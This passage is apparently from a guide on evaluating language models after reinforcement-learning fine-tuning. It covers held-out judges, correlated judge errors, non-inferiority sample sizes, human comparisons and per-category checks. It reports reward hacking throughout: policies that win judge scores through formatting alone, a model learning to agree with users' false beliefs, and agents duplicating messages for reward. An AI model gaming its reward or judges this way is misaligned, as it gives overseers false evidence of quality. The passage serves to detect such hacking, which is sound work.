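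No study seems to have directly compared a quality judge with a KL penalty or data mixing while keeping the target reward and starting model the same. Li and colleagues came closest when they replaced their preference model with a KL penalty and got slightly better results, but they also changed the starting model. Ackermann's team compared a KL penalty with gradient regularisation under a single judge, so their results concern how to limit a judge's mistakes, not whether to use a judge. The biography task used a quality judge and a KL penalty together, and the combination failed, so we can't tell which of them did more.

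Without such a comparison, developers have to choose based on how each measure works. A KL penalty suits a developer who fears strange or broken text and needs only a modest change in behaviour. It is a poor fit if the target behaviour is rare in the starting model, because it penalises the change the developer wants. Mixing is suited to preventing damage on prompts outside the narrow task. Of the three, only a judge can reward an unusual answer for being good and penalise a familiar one for being incomplete, so it has the best chance of preventing the omissions that rewards for brevity or accuracy encourage.

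A fair test would tune each method until all the policies reached the same target score, then compare the quality of their answers. Otherwise, a strong KL penalty could appear to preserve quality only because the policy had learned very little.

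## How can one check that quality was preserved?

The training judge's score can't show whether quality was preserved, because training raises it whether the answers improve or only fool the judge. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training judge's score peaked at or just before the final checkpoint. In two of those runs, scores from a panel of stronger judges had already peaked and started to fall.

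A sound test compares the trained model with the reference model in four ways, using prompts that the trained model never saw in training. A held-out judge, which took no part in training, compares their answers. People do the same for a sample, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Programs score both models on tasks that fall outside the trained behaviour and have checkable answers. The developer also looks for verbal habits that the reference model didn't have.

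### Judges that took no part in training

A held-out judge doesn't share the training judge's individual quirks, but it may share its general weaknesses. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to write preambles, which are instructions placed before a user's question. A second, frozen model then answered the question, and the reward was the score from 1 to 10 that one judge, Command R+, gave the answer. The table shows average scores for one frozen model, Command R7B, on MT-Bench:

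| Evaluator | Without preambles | With preambles |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (training judge) | 7.29 | 7.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.71 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 |
| Human experts | 6.22 | 6.24 |

All three held-out judges gave higher scores to the answers written with preambles, but experts who didn't know which answers had preambles saw almost no difference. The training judge's scores rose most on mathematics and reasoning questions. Yet across the three frozen models, 44.2% of final answers to those questions were correct with preambles and 45.9% without. The answers written with preambles had a clearer layout, often with a heading for each step, and Alazraki and colleagues suspect that this alone raised the judges' scores.

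The human ratings may be too imprecise to rule out a real improvement as large as the 0.31 points measured with GPT-4o-mini. The experts rated 240 answers of each kind. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points (an assumed figure) and the two sets were independent, the difference of 0.02 would have a 95% interval of about ±0.45. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence that the judges were rewarding appearance.

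Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the standard. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel provides as much information as

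$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would provide only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this set and better on two others. The questions were difficult, but the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on an easier test, which involved choosing between chatbot answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLM judges and a different type of grading model.

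The held-out judge should therefore come from a different family than both the policy and the training judge, though this only reduces the problem. Its instructions should also differ from the training judge's. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel was not used in training, yet it favoured the trained policy when given the training rubric and the original model without it.

Weaknesses that a held-out judge shares with the training judge tend to favour the trained policy, so a clear loss is more informative than a draw. The exception is when the held-out judge reacts to the target behaviour itself. If the policy learned to be brief and the judge scores long answers higher, the win rate falls even when the shorter answers are just as good. One remedy is to prompt the reference model for brief answers too.

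Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check for rubric-based training that needs no second judge. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers are when the policy can't see the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric by default. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's rubric score, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. A developer can use the measure to decide when to stop training against a weak judge, but it can't reveal damage to qualities the rubric doesn't cover.

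### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose a held-out judge compares the two models on 250 prompts and the trained model wins exactly half. The standard error of this win rate is $\sqrt{0.25/250}$, or 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 56%.

Failing to find a statistically significant loss does not justify reporting "no degradation", because a test can miss a real loss, especially if it uses few comparisons. If the true win rate were 47%, a one-sided 5% test with 250 comparisons would detect the loss only about a quarter of the time.

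To show that any loss is small, the developer needs a non-inferiority test, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) briefly describes. Before the evaluation, the developer chooses a margin, the largest loss that would still count as "the same". The trained model passes only if the confidence interval rules out a loss as large as the margin. With a margin of 3 points, the whole interval for the win rate must lie above 47%, since equal quality would give 50%.

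The number of comparisons this takes is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\,\sigma}{m}\right)^2$$

where $m$ is the margin and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single result, which is 0.5 when wins and losses are equally likely. The value 1.645 limits the chance of passing a model whose true loss equals the margin to 5%. The value 0.842 gives an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. For a margin of 3 points, $n$ is (2.487 × 0.5/0.03)², or about 1,700. The trained model would then pass with an observed win rate of 49% or more. With only 250 comparisons, it would need at least 52.2%, which an unchanged model reaches about a quarter of the time.

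| Largest acceptable loss | Comparisons needed if quality hasn't changed | Comparisons needed if the true loss is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 155 | 190 |
| 5 points | 620 | 970 |
| 3 points | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| 2 points | 3,900 | 15,500 |
| 1 point | 15,500 | Impossible |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Ties reduce that number somewhat. If 30% of comparisons are ties and each counts as half a win, $\sigma$ falls to 0.42 and a 3-point margin needs about 1,200 comparisons. The recipe's 95% interval is slightly stricter than a one-sided 5% test and would need about 2,200 comparisons for the same margin without ties.

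*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses the same formula to test that compressing a model neither lowers nor raises its accuracy by more than a set margin. The formula underestimates the sample size this requires. The model must pass one test for a loss and another for a gain, and if it has an 80% chance of passing each, it passes both only 60% of the time. For 80% power overall, 1.282 should replace 0.842 in the formula, which raises the required sample size for a 3-point margin to about 2,400. A developer who only wants to rule out a loss doesn't need the second test.

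Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance. Choosing the margin after seeing the results defeats its purpose, because some margin is always wide enough for the model to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) handles this by reporting the smallest margin its data would support and describing it only as the size of effect the data rule out. One of its replications, with 33 observations, could rule out only effects larger than 0.43 standard deviations, so the study counts that result as inconclusive.

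Small losses can also accumulate. If a developer trains five behaviours in turn and compares each new model only with the previous one, every step might pass with a 2-point loss while the final model is clearly worse than the first. The developer can catch this by also comparing each new model with the original reference model.

### What people add

Human comparisons are the main protection against weaknesses that language-model judges share. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how far human and model judgements can diverge. Seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, one story was by a model trained to reason and the other was by an older or less specialised model from the same company. The students saw the stories side by side in random order, without the models' names, and had to choose one.

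The students preferred the reasoning model's story in 55.2% of their votes, while the LLM judge preferred it in 98.3% of pairs. For DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, the judge chose R1 95% of the time, but the students chose it only 42.9% of the time. The researchers had selected the judge's settings for agreement with human ratings of earlier stories, which differed more in quality. That agreement didn't carry over to stories of similar quality. A developer who compares a policy with its own reference model is also comparing outputs of similar quality.

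Human votes are also uncertain. The students agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce, and the researchers' checks suggested that they had real differences in taste rather than that they worked carelessly. They preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o in 60.0% of 140 votes, with a 95% interval of 43.4% to 77.5%. Independent votes would have given an interval of about ±8 points, but the same seven people judged the same 20 pairs, so the 140 votes carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. In 12 of the study's 18 analyses, differences between readers contributed more to the uncertainty than differences between stories. A human test therefore needs many readers as well as many prompts.

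Few developers can pay people to judge 1,700 pairs, so a practical compromise is to have the held-out judge compare every pair and people compare a random sample. The sample is too small to rule out a modest loss of quality, but it can reveal bias in the judge. Suppose that on the same 250 pairs, the judge gives the trained model a 52% win rate and people give it 42%. If their verdicts differ on 40% of the pairs, the 10-point gap has a 95% interval of about ±8 points, which is good evidence that the judge is biased towards the trained model. This calculation assumes that the human verdicts are independent, so a different person should judge each pair as far as possible.

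Even when the models' names are hidden, readers can soon tell the models apart by the trained behaviour, for example if one model's answers are always more formal. Readers need to be told to judge whether each answer is correct, complete and useful. The developer can again ask the reference model to write in the target style, so that both models' answers share it.

### Damage that an average hides

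Suppose 5% of prompts contain a false belief, and the trained model wins only 20% of comparisons on them because it has learned to agree with users. If it wins 50% on all other prompts, its overall win rate is 48.5%. A test with 1,700 comparisons and a 3-point margin would pass this model about one time in three, and a failure wouldn't show which prompts caused it. If the model instead wins 51.6% on the other prompts, its overall win rate is 50%, which hides the loss completely, and the test would pass it about 80% of the time.

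This damage is easy to see if the developer computes a separate win rate for each kind of prompt. About 85 of the 1,700 prompts would contain a false belief, and a 20% win rate on those would be far below 50% even with its 95% interval of roughly ±9 points. The developer has to choose the categories based on what the target reward might damage, and include extra prompts from rare ones. OpenAI's goblins were also concentrated in one category, the responses of a single personality.

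Checking many categories separately creates false alarms, since one in twenty will fail a 5% test by chance. For tasks with right and wrong answers, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "max drop" test. It finds the category with the largest loss relative to its uncertainty, then simulates how large the worst loss would be if nothing had changed. A pooled test, which combines all categories, is better at detecting a small loss spread across them. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points and the pooled test did not detect a loss (p = 0.21), but the max drop test did (p = 0.014). The paper covers many versions, so this one result could be chance.

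Both tests compare the models question by question. Suppose the trained model fails 70 of 1,000 questions that the reference model solved, and solves 40 that it failed. If neither model were better, each of these 110 differences would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and 70 or more losses would occur only about 0.3% of the time. Comparing the two accuracies, say 67% and 64%, as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a probability of about 8%, and the loss would go undetected. With about 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues could detect a drop of 0.3 points.

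Two models with the same accuracy can behave differently. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. Some changes are harmless noise. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same model or moved it to different hardware, 1.3% to 2.8% of its results changed. Running the reference model twice shows how much change to expect without any training.

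Scores on checkable tasks can mislead when training changes an answer's style, because a program has to find the final answer in the text. Singh found that changing only how the answer was extracted moved one model's measured accuracy on school arithmetic from 23.2% to 56.6%. A policy trained to write formally might state its results in a way the program doesn't recognise, so the developer should read some of the answers marked wrong.

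### Searching for new habits

Judges and readers who see one pair of answers at a time can easily miss a habit like the goblins, so counting works better. The developer can have both models answer the same prompts, including ordinary ones unrelated to the target, and list the words, openings and formats whose frequency changed most. This takes many answers, because a phrase that rises from 0.1% to 0.3% of answers will probably appear at most once in 250 answers from each model, but about 10 and 30 times in 10,000 from each. Such large samples are practical because no judge has to read them.

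Comparing high-reward with low-reward rollouts for the same prompt shows whether the reward favours a habit. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses such data to predict which behaviours will spread. It multiplies the share of rollouts that show a behaviour by their average advantage, then scales the result by a constant fitted to one training run and reused for others. Before scaling, a phrase in 2% of rollouts with an average advantage of +0.5 scores 0.01, while a phrase in 20% of rollouts with an average advantage of +0.1 scores 0.02 and so deserves attention first. This score predicted changes in behaviour better than the behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning did.

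Counting words requires some idea of which words to count. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first looked for patterns in a model's internal activity, then confirmed them with keyword counts. The agents earned a small reward for each message they sent and learned to send duplicates. To the researchers' surprise, the agents also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing.

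A language model can also read the rollouts. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a system that audits suspicious high-reward rollouts and distinguishes real reward hacking from errors by the judge, faults in the environment and overly permissive rubrics, since each problem needs a different fix. Gupta and Joshi report that the auditing agent built by Wang and colleagues flagged all six hacked runs in the planted-bias experiment without seeing the judge. But six runs with known, simple biases are an easy test, and a language-model auditor may overlook the same faults as the judge. People should therefore read some of the highest-scoring answers too, especially those that the held-out judge and human readers rated differently.
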